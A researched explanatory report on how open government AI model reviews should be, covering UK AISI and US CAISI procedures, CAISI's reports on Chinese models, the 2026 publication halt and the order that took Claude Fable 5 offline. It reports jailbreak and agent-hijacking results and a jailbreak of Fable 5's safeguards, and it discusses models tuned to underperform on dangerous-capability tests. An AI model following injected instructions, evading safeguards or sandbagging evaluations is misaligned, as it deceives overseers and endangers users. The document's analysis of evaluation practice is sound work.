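# Transparency in government reviews of AI models: predictability for developers, gaming and public trust

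## What a government review of an AI model involves and what can be disclosed

In a government review of an AI model, a state body examines what the model can do and how well its safeguards hold. The reviewers may run their own tests or work from documents the developer supplies. Some reviewers can stop a release, while others can only advise. Most of this work concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, because they might help someone break into computer networks or build a biological or chemical weapon. Testing a model before its developer releases it is called pre-deployment evaluation.

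A government review of an AI model involves a standard, tests, scores and reasons for any action the government takes, all of which could be published. Developers want much of this information because their release dates may depend on the outcome. Reviewers worry that developers who know the tests will train their models to pass them. Everyone else has to decide how far to rely on a verdict they mostly cannot check. Governments have resolved these conflicts in quite different ways.

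### The steps of a review

*Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes how Britain's AI Security Institute tested models after roughly a year of work. The institute first asks for access to the version of the model that the developer means to release and to a "helpful-only" version, which the developer has not trained to refuse harmful requests. It also wants to be able to switch off safeguards and fine-tune the model (train it further on a narrow set of examples). If testers had only the release version, its refusals could hide some of the model's skills, and determined users sometimes get round refusals. The developer's engineers also talk to the testers and share their own test results for comparison.

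Testing then has three tiers, which take increasing effort. The first is automated and consists of question sets, which another AI model grades against experts' marking schemes, and tasks such as finding a "flag" hidden in a target computer system. The tests take a few days, and the whole round, with quality checks and a report, takes one to two weeks. If the model seems much more capable than earlier ones in a worrying field, staff spend another one to two weeks probing it by hand and devising new attacks on its safeguards. The top tier takes several weeks. Specialists try at length to get the model to provide harmful help, and the institute may run trials that compare people using the model with people using existing tools such as internet search. The institute called these tiers a work in progress, so a developer can treat the durations as a guide but hardly as a commitment.

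The developer receives the report before release, in time to fix what the testers found, but it does not receive everything. The institute asks for "non-logging guarantees", promises that the developer will not record what testers type into the model, because those records would reveal the test items (the questions, tasks and scoring rules). It wants to share enough for developers to trust and act on its findings "without revealing our full testing methodology". It was still working out how to tell developers about findings that touch on national security.

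A review may or may not lead to a decision. The institute considered the science too young for a review to certify a model as safe. It hoped eventually to set thresholds for the measured levels at which a model counts as dangerous, and to say in advance which test results would cross them, but it had only begun that work. Under an arrangement like this, the developer decides what to do with the report. Governments sometimes go further. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) mentions that the US administration required Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to suspend access to one of them.

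### The reviewers and their agreements with developers

The UK's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in February 2025. The US government established its American counterpart, the US AI Safety Institute, after President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. It sits inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), according to NIST. In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). President Trump had just said he would officially rename artificial intelligence "superintelligence", according to IANS's *Trump plans to rename AI ‘superintelligence’* (2026).

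The centre makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of risks such as cyberattack and biological and chemical weapons, according to NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. Executive Order 14409, of June 2026, assigns a classified benchmark of cyber skills to other agencies. The centre has $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget, and in November 2026 it had no permanent director, as ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported. The administration was also planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relied on a report in The Information. Reviews are therefore harder for developers to predict, partly because they don't know who will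 be in charge.

The first American testing agreements date from August 2024, when NIST announced memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI in *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The memoranda gave the institute access to major new models before and after release. The institute planned to work with its British partner to suggest safety improvements to both companies. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, described the memoranda as not legally binding.

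In May 2026 the centre also signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models that were still unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often supplied models with safeguards reduced or removed. The new agreements allow testing in classified settings, and evaluators from other parts of government may take part through the TRAINS Taskforce. The taskforce drew on more than ten agencies by that month, according to an update to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. NIST also said that the centre had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to fit the commerce secretary's directives. MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI* identifies these as the 2024 agreements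 with Anthropic and OpenAI, so their original terms lasted less than two years.

NIST did not state any confidentiality terms in either announcement, such as who may see a result, whether a developer can veto publication, or how long test items stay secret. The Congressional Research Service found that the 2024 agreements did not provide for public transparency about testing. NIST described a flow of information between developers and the government. The public learned that more than 40 evaluations had taken place, but very little about what most of them found.

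Britain also relies on developers' consent. The government has memoranda with Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere that include commitments to work with the AI Security Institute. Developers can come under outside pressure to withhold that consent. According to a Telegraph report relayed by The Straits Times in *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), the Trump administration at one point asked American developers not to give the institute new models before release, but had dropped the request by October 2026.

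### What a reviewer can disclose, and to whom

People often call a review "transparent" or "secret" as though openness came in a single quantity. A reviewer can publish a threshold and hide every test item, or publish a score without a word on how it arrived at it. Five kinds of information are worth keeping apart:

- Criteria and threshold: the written standards against which reviewers judge a model, including any level at which it fails or counts as dangerous.
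- Procedure and timetable: who reviews, which models they review, in what order things happen and how long each step takes.
- Test items and methods: the questions, tasks and scoring rules, and the techniques that testers use to bring out a model's full ability.
- Results: what the model scored and where its safeguards gave way.
- Reasons for a decision: how the government got from the results to a release, a delay or a ban.

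What a reviewer can disclose depends as much on who receives the information as on what it contains. The reviewed developer can act on what it learns and has the strongest motive to misuse it. Outside technical experts, such as academics and independent testing groups, can check the reviewer's work and can be given information under a promise of secrecy. Anything disclosed to the public, including legislators, journalists and customers, also reaches rival developers and would-be attackers.

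| Kind of information | Reviewed developer | Outside technical experts | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria and threshold | Can check its own model before submitting it; can also aim to land just short of the line | Can argue that the line is in the wrong place | Learns what the government counts as dangerous |
| Procedure and timetable | Can plan a release date | Can judge whether the testers had enough time | Learns that reviews happen and who answers for them |
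| Test items and methods | Can reproduce a score it disputes; can train the model on the items | Can repeat the test and find its mistakes | Has little direct use for them; attackers may have more |
| Results | Can repair weak safeguards | Can set them against the developer's own claims | Can compare models, as car buyers compare crash tests |
| Reasons for a decision | Can fix the right fault, or contest the decision | Can check whether the decision follows from the results | Can hold the government to account |

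ABC News has also compared AI reviews to the crash tests in the table. The US road safety agency runs cars into walls, publishes the data and sets national standards. AI reviewers have seldom done anything comparable. In December 2024 the AI Security Institute published the joint British and American evaluation of OpenAI's o1 model. However, *CAISI Letter* (2026), from Senator Budd's office, cites reports that the American centre was later ordered to stop publishing its findings.

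### Predictability, gaming and public trust

Predictability is how well a developer can foresee whether, when and on what grounds a review will affect a release. One could measure it by asking developers to record their forecasts before they submit a model, then comparing these with what happened. Published criteria and timetables should help, because a developer can then run similar tests itself and schedule time for the review. They help much less if the reviewer keeps changing them, which it may have to do in such a new field. The AI Security Institute, for example, wrote that it routinely revises its approach. A detailed rule that changes after four months could mislead a developer more than a vague rule that stays in place for two years.

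Gaming means raising a test result without improving the quality that the test should measure. In a test for dangerous skills, a lower score is better, so a developer would game it by making the model look weaker than it is. The institute warned that someone might manipulate AI systems to fail particular tasks. The usual way to detect gaming is to compare scores on items the developer could have seen with scores on a held-out test, whose items the reviewer has kept from developers. If the two sets are equally hard and the scores differ widely, the developer has probably tuned the model to the known items, on purpose or by accident. Publishing test items makes gaming easier, and publishing a threshold gives developers a target. But keeping the items secret no longer protects the test if one company gets hold of them privately, and outsiders who have never seen the items would struggle to notice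 that the company's scores look odd.

Public trust here means the share of people who say they would rely on the reviewer's judgement of a model. Surveys can track it before and after a disclosure. It is the hardest of these measures to interpret, since people may trust a poor review or distrust a careful one, so a survey is more useful alongside an independent check of the reviews themselves. Openness could raise trust by letting experts confirm the work and say so. It could also lower trust if readers see alarming scores and have nothing to compare them with, or raise it too far if people take a published result for the safety certificate that the British institute declined to issue. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* asserts that cooperation between government and industry builds public trust. This is a company's argument for testing,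 and it does not settle whether the public needs to see the results.

Disclosure also spreads technical knowledge. Other testers can adopt a good method instead of devising a worse one, but readers may also learn from the same document how to remove a model's safeguards. The British institute considers such material sensitive enough to restrict even among its own staff.

### One model's path through a review

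Suppose a company plans to release a model called Heron on 2 March. It has a voluntary agreement with a testing institute that works like Britain's, and on 2 February it hands over the release version and the helpful-only version. The company knows the broad fields of testing and the usual length of each tier. It does not know the threshold for hacking skills, which the institute has set at 35 tasks out of 50. Outside experts and the public do not know that Heron exists. Most of the institute's staff would not know either, since the British institute uses one code name for each main company and another for each pre-deployment exercise.

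By 16 February the automated round is over. Heron has solved 31 of the 50 tasks, compared with 22 for the best earlier model, and the institute moves to testing by hand. The company learns that there will be a second round, which may last until the planned release on 2 March. Nobody outside the institute and the company has heard anything yet. A third round would delay the release by weeks. If the institute had told the company in January how large a jump triggers another round, the company could have run its own hacking tasks and picked a later date. If the company had also known about the threshold of 35, it would have seen how close Heron was, and it might have been tempted to make the model do worse on that sort of task without removing the underlying skill.

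The report reaches the company on 2 March. It gives the score and describes a way of wording requests that gets past Heron's safeguards, but it leaves out the tasks. The company spends a week working on the safeguards and releases Heron on 9 March. The release notes mention that a government institute tested the model, which is the first the public hears of any review. A month later the institute publishes a one-page summary giving the score, 31 out of 50. Experts can see that Heron scored higher than its predecessor, but without at least a few sample tasks they cannot tell whether 31 is alarming or ordinary. They also cannot tell whether the fix worked, because the institute tested Heron before the company changed the safeguards.

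If the government could stop a release and did so on 2 March without giving reasons, the company would not know whether to strengthen the safeguards, which might take a week, or retrain the model to remove the skill, which might take months. Experts would have no results to debate. The public would see that the product was late, but might never find out that a government had held it back.

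## The US testing centre's public reports and the order to stop them

The real American centre has sometimes published far more than the one page in the Heron example, including scores, settings and error bars. It has done so for only a few models, and since 2025 all of them have been Chinese. In June 2026 Trump administration officials reportedly told it to stop publishing reports. More reports on Chinese models came out within weeks, so the order was either narrower than the press understood or short-lived.

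### The reports on Chinese models

President Trump's AI Action Plan directs the centre to publish evaluations of frontier models from China. The first, published on 30 September 2025, covered three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. The centre compared them with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks (standard sets of tasks with a scoring rule), some public and some private. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the best American model outperformed the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark and solved over 20% more of the software and hacking tasks.

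The differences in security were much larger. In one set of tests the centre tried to hijack AI agents by feeding them malicious instructions while they worked on a task for a user. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times more likely to follow them than agents built on American frontier models. When testers used a common jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets round a model's refusals, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Commerce Secretary Lutnick summarised the results by saying that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind".

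In December 2025 the centre published a shorter report on Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. CAISI found that the model solved 56% of the problems in SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of real software faults, against 63% for GPT-5 and 67% for Opus 4. On one mathematics contest it scored 93%, against 92% for GPT-5. The testers also asked it political questions. Its answers in Chinese matched about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points, compared with 7% for its answers in English.

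The report on DeepSeek V4 Pro, of 1 May 2026, is the most useful for the question of gaming, because it puts public tests beside held-out ones. These are some of the scores that CAISI gave:

| Test | Available to developers? | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | Yes | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software faults) | Yes | 81% | 79% | 74% |
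| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking puzzles) | Yes | 71% | 46% | 32% (estimated from a sample) |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | No | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 semi-private (abstract puzzles) | No, though a few outside parties may have seen it | 79% | 63% | 46% |

The centre gave each model a single score using item response theory, a method from school examinations, with models as the students and tasks as the exam questions. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ, and the model solves the task with probability σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) converts any number into a probability. The centre finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, then puts the abilities on a scale where 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, Opus 4.6 999 and GPT-5.5 1260. So on a task that DeepSeek's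 model solves half the time, Opus 4.6 should succeed about 76% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%.

By DeepSeek's own figures, V4 Pro was about as good as American models released two months earlier. The centre put it level with GPT-5, which was eight months old. V4 Pro was one point behind Opus 4.6 on science questions but 16 and 17 points behind on the two held-out tests, as one would expect if DeepSeek had tuned the model to the public tests. But the held-out tests measure different skills and may be harder, and V4 Pro also did badly on the hacking puzzles, which are public. Perhaps DeepSeek just reported the tests its model was good at. The centre had ruled out such selection in its own evaluation by committing to its list of benchmarks in advance.

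### What outside experts can check

All these Chinese models are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run the trained model, so an outside laboratory can repeat much of the centre's work. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), a 21-page report on a model from another Chinese company, contains the centre's fullest instructions. It lists the chips, the compressed version of the model that the centre ran, the agent software and the limits on how much text an agent could read and write during a task. It also includes the wording of a special prompt from Z.ai for the mathematics tests, without which scores were 5–10% lower.

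Small details like that prompt matter a lot to anyone repeating a test, which is why the centre first reproduced some of the developers' published scores to check that it had set the models up properly.

Outsiders cannot run the centre's private tests, which are PortBench, the hijacking test and the two sets of dangerous questions about hacking and biology, although the centre describes roughly what each contains. They also can't fully repeat the American half of the comparison, because the centre tested ability using versions of the American models that had some safeguards switched off and are not available to the public.

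The descriptions are still good enough to show where a comparison is lopsided. When the centre tested safeguards for the GLM-5.2 report, the American models had all their usual protections, including separate filters that screen for dangerous topics. The Chinese models had no added filters, because someone who downloads them would have none. The comparison fairly reflects what a user gets, but it is a less fair measure of how carefully each company trained its model. A reader who saw only the headline could easily confuse the two.

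Readers can also compare published results from one report to the next. The centre gave GLM-5.2 21.4% on ExploitBench, a public test of how well models turn known software flaws into working attacks. A report two weeks later gave the same model 24%. The difference is small and may come from a change in the set-up, but outsiders could not have asked about it if either report had stayed private.

The centre's public reports don't help developers much with predictability. The centre ranks models against each other and places them on a timeline of American releases, but it sets no threshold. An American company could read every report and still not know what score would cause problems for its next model.

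### Forty evaluations, five reports

NIST said in May 2026 that the centre had "completed" more than 40 evaluations. Some news sites instead described them as published. The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026), for example, credits the centre with a "public track record of more than forty evaluations".

The public record before June 2026 is much shorter, with five reports on seven models. Three of the reports are on Chinese models. The other two, produced jointly with Britain's AI Security Institute in late 2024, are on American ones. The institute lists them as pre-deployment evaluations of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. NIST's count of forty was of work under agreements with developers, and it has announced none with DeepSeek or Moonshot. If their models don't count towards the forty, the public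 reports cover only two of them.

So the centre treated American and Chinese models differently. After it became CAISI in June 2025, it published no separate report on any American model. American models appeared only for comparison, with their scores but little about their particular weaknesses. This is partly because the centre can download a Chinese open-weight model without asking anyone, whereas American companies hand over unreleased models voluntarily and could stop. The Action Plan also directs it to publish on Chinese models in particular. As a result, an American buyer could learn from the government how often hijacking attacks succeed against DeepSeek's agents, but could not get a comparable report on the American product they were more likely to be using.

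### The order of June 2026

The Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported on 9 June 2026 that administration officials had told the centre to stop publishing reports on its model reviews. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, was one of the officials who gave the instruction, according to the summary in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The pause was to last while the government implemented the previous week's Executive Order 14409 and its classified benchmark.

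The reason given was security. Officials were increasingly worried that people could use advanced models, particularly Anthropic's Mythos, for cyberattacks or biological weapons. Anthropic had at first given Mythos only to selected organisations so that they could look for weaknesses in software. It released a public version with extra safeguards in the same week as the Journal's story. The White House did not confirm the instruction, and its spokeswoman said only that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda.

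Gizmodo noted that the centre would keep evaluating models internally and working with other agencies. Outside experts and the public, however, would lose access to its reports. There was also a dispute over responsibilities, since some officials thought the executive order gave a new group work that the centre was already doing. Hsiao (2026), in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*, likewise described a debate in Washington about who should assess the most powerful systems. It is hard to tell how much of the decision was due to security concerns and how much to this dispute.

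### The arguments for resuming and for the halt

Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, wrote to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, on 26 June (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He argued that open findings help later researchers and the private groups that test models alongside the government. He also valued the centre's public comparisons of Chinese and American models, and wrote that its work on DeepSeek's security flaws helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese products.

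Budd conceded that the National Security Agency (NSA) had expertise the centre lacked, that adversaries might steal American technology and that hostile states might tamper with American systems. He asked the administration to let the centre publish "to the extent possible". His specific examples were all reports on Chinese models. His only argument for publishing results on American models, where the security objection is strongest, was the general one that it would help researchers.

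The reported reason for the halt is brief, but one can build a stronger case on it. Suppose the centre finds that an American model is unusually good at breaking into company networks. If it published that finding before the developer had fixed the safeguards, criminals would know which product to buy. Published scores could also reveal the classified threshold. If a model that scores 38% on a public hacking test goes on sale freely and one that scores 57% has to wait, readers, including developers, can guess that the threshold lies between those scores. American companies also might not hand over models with the safeguards removed if the centre could then publish an embarrassing report.

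These are good reasons to withhold some information for a time, but they don't justify stopping all publication. An attacker gains very little from a score on ExploitBench, which anyone can run on any model they have access to. The centre can also describe a weakness without showing how to exploit it, as it did when it reported how often GLM-5.2 answered dangerous biology questions but didn't print the questions. Delaying publication until the developer has fixed the fault would deal with the first worry. The worry about companies withdrawing is the hardest to dismiss, though both Anthropic and OpenAI took part in the published tests of 2024, and OpenAI was calling for a stronger centre only a week before the Journal's story.

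### What has appeared since

CAISI (2026) completed its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 8 July and released it on 17 July, less than six weeks after the reported order. The Associated Press therefore overstated the case in November 2026 when it reported, in a story that ABC News carried, that the centre had stopped publishing its research. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 to be probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, with hacking skills close to those of Opus 4.6. The model refused most openly malicious questions about hacking, but it refused none of the ten practical tasks in building attacks that the testers set it.

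The same report contains American results that the reported order might have been expected to stop. In the appendix, CAISI scored Mythos Preview at 57% on ExploitBench, compared with 41% for GPT-5.5 and 38% for Opus 4.8. The government therefore published a measure of Mythos's lead in hacking within weeks of a halt that officials had reportedly justified by citing the model's dangers.

A joint British and American report on Moonshot's Kimi K3 followed on 23 July. The testers ran the model on a simulated company network where a complete attack takes 32 steps. It reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, according to UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Kimi K3 finished the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. The testers were cautious about what this meant, because the network had no defenders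 and its designers had deliberately left a way through. This time the report mostly referred to the American models as "the most cyber-capable U.S. models" rather than by name. NIST also lists an item on GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August.

The most likely explanation is that the order covered only reports about American models, or that officials relaxed it for Chinese ones. If so, the order mostly confirmed what the centre was already doing.

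The centre has also published guidance on methods. In October, it worked with the government's cybersecurity agency and a centre at the NSA to issue ten voluntary practices for handling incidents that occur while companies train and test AI agents (gHale, 2026, *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents*; SI stands for "super intelligence"). On 24 November, it published a draft on measuring "uplift", which is how much more a person can do with a model's help than without it. The draft, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), is open for comment until 22 February 2027.

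How well guidance on methods substitutes for results depends on the expert. People who design tests get most of what they need from the guidance, because they can adopt sound methods, object to bad ones before they become official, and try out methods on any model they can download.

Publishing methods without results is much less useful to people who want to know whether a particular model is dangerous or whether the government tested it well. In a hypothetical uplift trial, 100 novices attempt a harmless stand-in for a step in making a weapon. Fifty have only the internet, and 5 succeed. The other 50 also have the model, and 15 succeed. From the method alone, an outside expert could tell that the government ran a sensible experiment, but not that the model tripled the success rate. A second laboratory would have no result to compare with its own. Trials with human volunteers are also slow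 and expensive, so few outsiders will repeat one. Publishing only methods probably keeps most of the benefit of full publication for ordinary benchmarks on open-weight models, because experts can produce the missing scores themselves. It keeps much less for uplift trials and unreleased models, where the government may have the only independent results.

### Reporting to the White House

The Associated Press story was mainly about who controls the centre. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, said its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics told the AP that the centre's findings "could be altered or muted" to suit the technology industry. Others thought being closer to the president might bring the centre more attention and money. ABC News noted that the centre had already lost two directors that year, one of them within days of his appointment.

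According to an earlier account by The Information, relayed by Reuters, Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross in the spring to help manage the centre, and the three officials due to move to the White House would report to them. If both accounts are right, one of the people who told the centre to stop publishing now helps to run it.

The centre's independence matters even if nobody alters its results, because officials could still choose which reports to publish. Suppose the centre tests 20 American models and finds serious weaknesses in 10. An independent centre would publish all 20 reports. If officials held back 8 of the bad ones, the public would see 12 reports, 10 of them reassuring. Each published report would be accurate, and an expert who repeated the tests would confirm it, but readers would conclude that one model in six has a serious weakness when the true figure is one in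 two. The centre's practice of choosing its benchmarks in advance prevents it from picking flattering tests, but doesn't stop officials from withholding reports.

There is little sign so far that anyone has altered results. The centre has published findings that fit poorly with Lutnick's statement about American dominance. For example, DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper to run than the closest American model on five of seven benchmarks, and none of the public hijacking attacks that the centre tried on GLM-5.2 succeeded. There is much stronger evidence of selection in which models are covered, since every model to get its own report since 2025 has been Chinese.

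The centre's responsibilities, including its agreements with developers and its testing of foreign models, are not written into law, as Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out. An administration can therefore change what the centre publishes, or whom it answers to, without Congress's approval.

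## The June 2026 order that took Claude Fable 5 offline

On 12 June 2026 Commerce Secretary Lutnick, whose department oversees the centre, ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before letting any foreign national use its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone. The order came three days after the Wall Street Journal reported the halt on publication, and ten days after President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which sets up a voluntary review and disclaims compulsory licensing.

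### From release to restoration

Fable 5 is the public version of Mythos, with safeguards against its use for hacking. Mythos 5 is the same model with fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to selected partners in a programme called Project Glasswing.

- 9 June: Anthropic releases both models.
- 11 June, evening: Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, tells administration officials that its researchers have found a way round Fable 5's safeguards, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).
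- 12 June, 1 pm in Washington: officials phone Anthropic and give it 90 minutes to take both models down, by the company's account.
- 12 June, 5:21 pm: Lutnick's letter arrives.
- 12 June, 9:59 pm: Willison (2026), who is running a script to see when Fable 5 will stop working, loses access.
- 26 June: Lutnick allows Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations. Fable 5 stays off.
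- 30 June: Lutnick lifts the controls on both models.
- 1 July: Fable 5 returns to customers worldwide.

The order was lifted on conditions. According to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), Anthropic committed to detecting and dealing with security risks, working with the government on standards for current and future releases, and reporting malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to bring back the licence requirement if Anthropic broke these commitments or "should circumstances change". The detailed terms are not public, but Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes one practical change, a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases.

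### Why a rule about foreign nationals stopped service to everyone

Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, which the Commerce Department sends privately to tell one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. Such letters take effect immediately, without public consultation. The department has used them fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and public rules often follow, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026).

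This letter covered any "foreign person" anywhere, including those on Anthropic's own staff. American export law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as a "deemed export" to that person's home country, so the letter covered a Canadian on a work visa in Chicago as well as a customer in Toronto. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Leaving the models running while it developed one would have risked a violation every time an unidentified foreigner used them.

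Lutnick cited two legal powers, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other allows the Commerce Department to require a licence for exports that might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. The department had never before used these powers to restrict access to an AI model worldwide.

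It is doubtful that using a model over the internet counts as an export. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department's export bureau said that remote use of cloud software does not. In January the House of Representatives passed a bill that would extend export law to remote access, which suggests that its members thought the bureau lacked that power. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Fable users never see the model's source code or its weights (the learned numbers that make it work). Commerce could reply that rivals can copy a model's skills by training their own model on its answers. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) thought the legal framework was at least plausible, because some answers might themselves be controlled technology. Whoever is right, a developer who read the bureau's published opinions in May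 would have concluded that it could sell access without a licence.

### What officials told Anthropic, and when

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Lutnick's letter gave no "specific details" of the security concern, and the company had received only verbal evidence of a weakness. Reuters and Bloomberg both saw the letter. Reuters reported that Lutnick feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or elsewhere could deploy the models (published in Dawn as *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026). Bloomberg reported that he gave no basis for the restrictions (published in News Times as *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, 2026). Both reports can be right, because Lutnick named a legal ground but not the facts behind it.

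By that evening, Anthropic had seen a demonstration of the technique and read a report that it believed had prompted the order, but it had to work out the connection itself.

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers and used to be his AI "czar", gave the administration's side on 13 June. Officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, he wrote, and had acted "reluctantly" when Amodei refused (Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) carries his account). Other officials spoke anonymously, as did people close to the company, in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) and elsewhere. The two sides conflict on most of what matters:

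| Point in dispute | Administration's account | Anthropic's account |
|---|---|---|
| Before release | Anthropic failed to honour the new executive order | The government explicitly approved Fable 5's release |
| Warning on 12 June | Officials spent hours asking Anthropic to act | Officials called at 1 pm, set a 90-minute deadline and gave no details |
| Amodei's response | He refused to fix or withdraw the model | The company never refused to fix anything |
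| The weakness | It opened the way to a cyber weapon | It was minor, and other public models could do the same |

The dispute over Amodei's response may be partly about words. According to Politico's story *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026), he asked for more time and information but did not commit to withdrawing the model. Officials who had set a 90-minute deadline could easily have taken that as a refusal.

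Anthropic has offered more evidence about how serious the weakness was. It tested eight other models, including some of its own older ones and one from China, and all of them could reproduce the single demonstration of an attack in Amazon's report. Anthropic was testing its own product, but Katie Moussouris, a security specialist who read the report after Anthropic showed it to her, also told Axios that the government's response seemed out of line with it. According to Anthropic, researchers at the Commerce Department's testing centre examined the safeguards from before and after the repair and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong".

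According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the export bureau, told a House committee in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks. When members asked who did such work, he pointed to the testing centre. A White House official had earlier told Politico that the National Security Agency had looked at Amazon's findings. Less than a day passed between Amazon's call and Lutnick's letter. Outsiders cannot tell from these accounts which agency did the analysis behind the decision, or what that analysis found.

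### What a developer could have foreseen

Anthropic had no published standard to check its model against. After the shutdown, an official told Axios that other models did not reach the bar Mythos had set, and that any model at or above it would have to go through the administration. That is little help to a rival that doesn't know how officials compare models with Mythos. The government could publish a scale for the seriousness of jailbreaks without revealing any particular jailbreak. Anthropic has proposed scoring them on how much they add to existing tools, how many kinds of attack they allow, how easily someone could turn them into a real attack and how easily people can find them. By Anthropic's own tests, the Amazon finding would score low on the first measure, so the company has an interest in this scale.

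Anthropic had only hours of notice, and its customers had none. Officials had threatened export controls a couple of weeks earlier, over a foreign organisation's access to Mythos. They had also made clear that Fable 5 would be the first test case for the executive order, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. So Anthropic knew that officials were watching, but not what would make them act. Giving the company more notice would not have exposed the weakness, since its own engineers had to repair it. Public notice is more dangerous, because attackers given a day's warning might have rushed to use Fable 5 while they could.

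The government could have given its full reasons to Anthropic in confidence and a shorter version to everyone else. Just Security suggested that Commerce explain the nature of the threat, what would remove it and whether other models were likely to share it. A notice might have read: "A reported technique gets past some of Fable 5's safeguards against hacking. We have given Anthropic the details and are checking comparable models. We will lift this order when government testers find that new safeguards stop the technique in 99 of 100 attempts." An attacker would have learned almost nothing from this notice beyond what Anthropic published anyway.

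Anthropic also had no obvious way to contest the order. Lutnick explained how to apply for a licence, but an application is a request for permission, and the company could not use it to dispute the facts. Kessler said that is-informed letters do not necessarily go through the multi-agency review that licence applications get. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, and Lutnick lifted the controls a week later. Secret evidence need not rule out a hearing, because judges or officials with security clearance can examine it in private. On 18 June, four members of Congress, two from each party, asked Lutnick about his standards and evidence and offered him a classified meeting (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026).

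Lutnick wrote only that the order would last "until further notice", without saying what would get it lifted. Sacks said publicly that the administration wanted to lift it once Anthropic had fixed the weakness, but he didn't say how officials would judge a fix. A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that lifting it might depend on an "attitude fix". Even after the partial restoration of 26 June, it was unclear what Anthropic had done to satisfy the government (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*). Officials could have stated the standard for a fix at the start without describing the technique.

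### The case for acting fast and in secret

If the government's worst fears had been right, it would have made sense to switch the model off first and argue afterwards. Hundreds of millions of people would have had a model that could help them break into hospitals and banks, and a full public explanation would have told criminals what to look for. The company best placed to judge the danger would also have been losing money every hour its model was off. In *The Once And Future Fable #2*, TheZvi thought Anthropic was probably right this time but warned against assuming it would be right next time.

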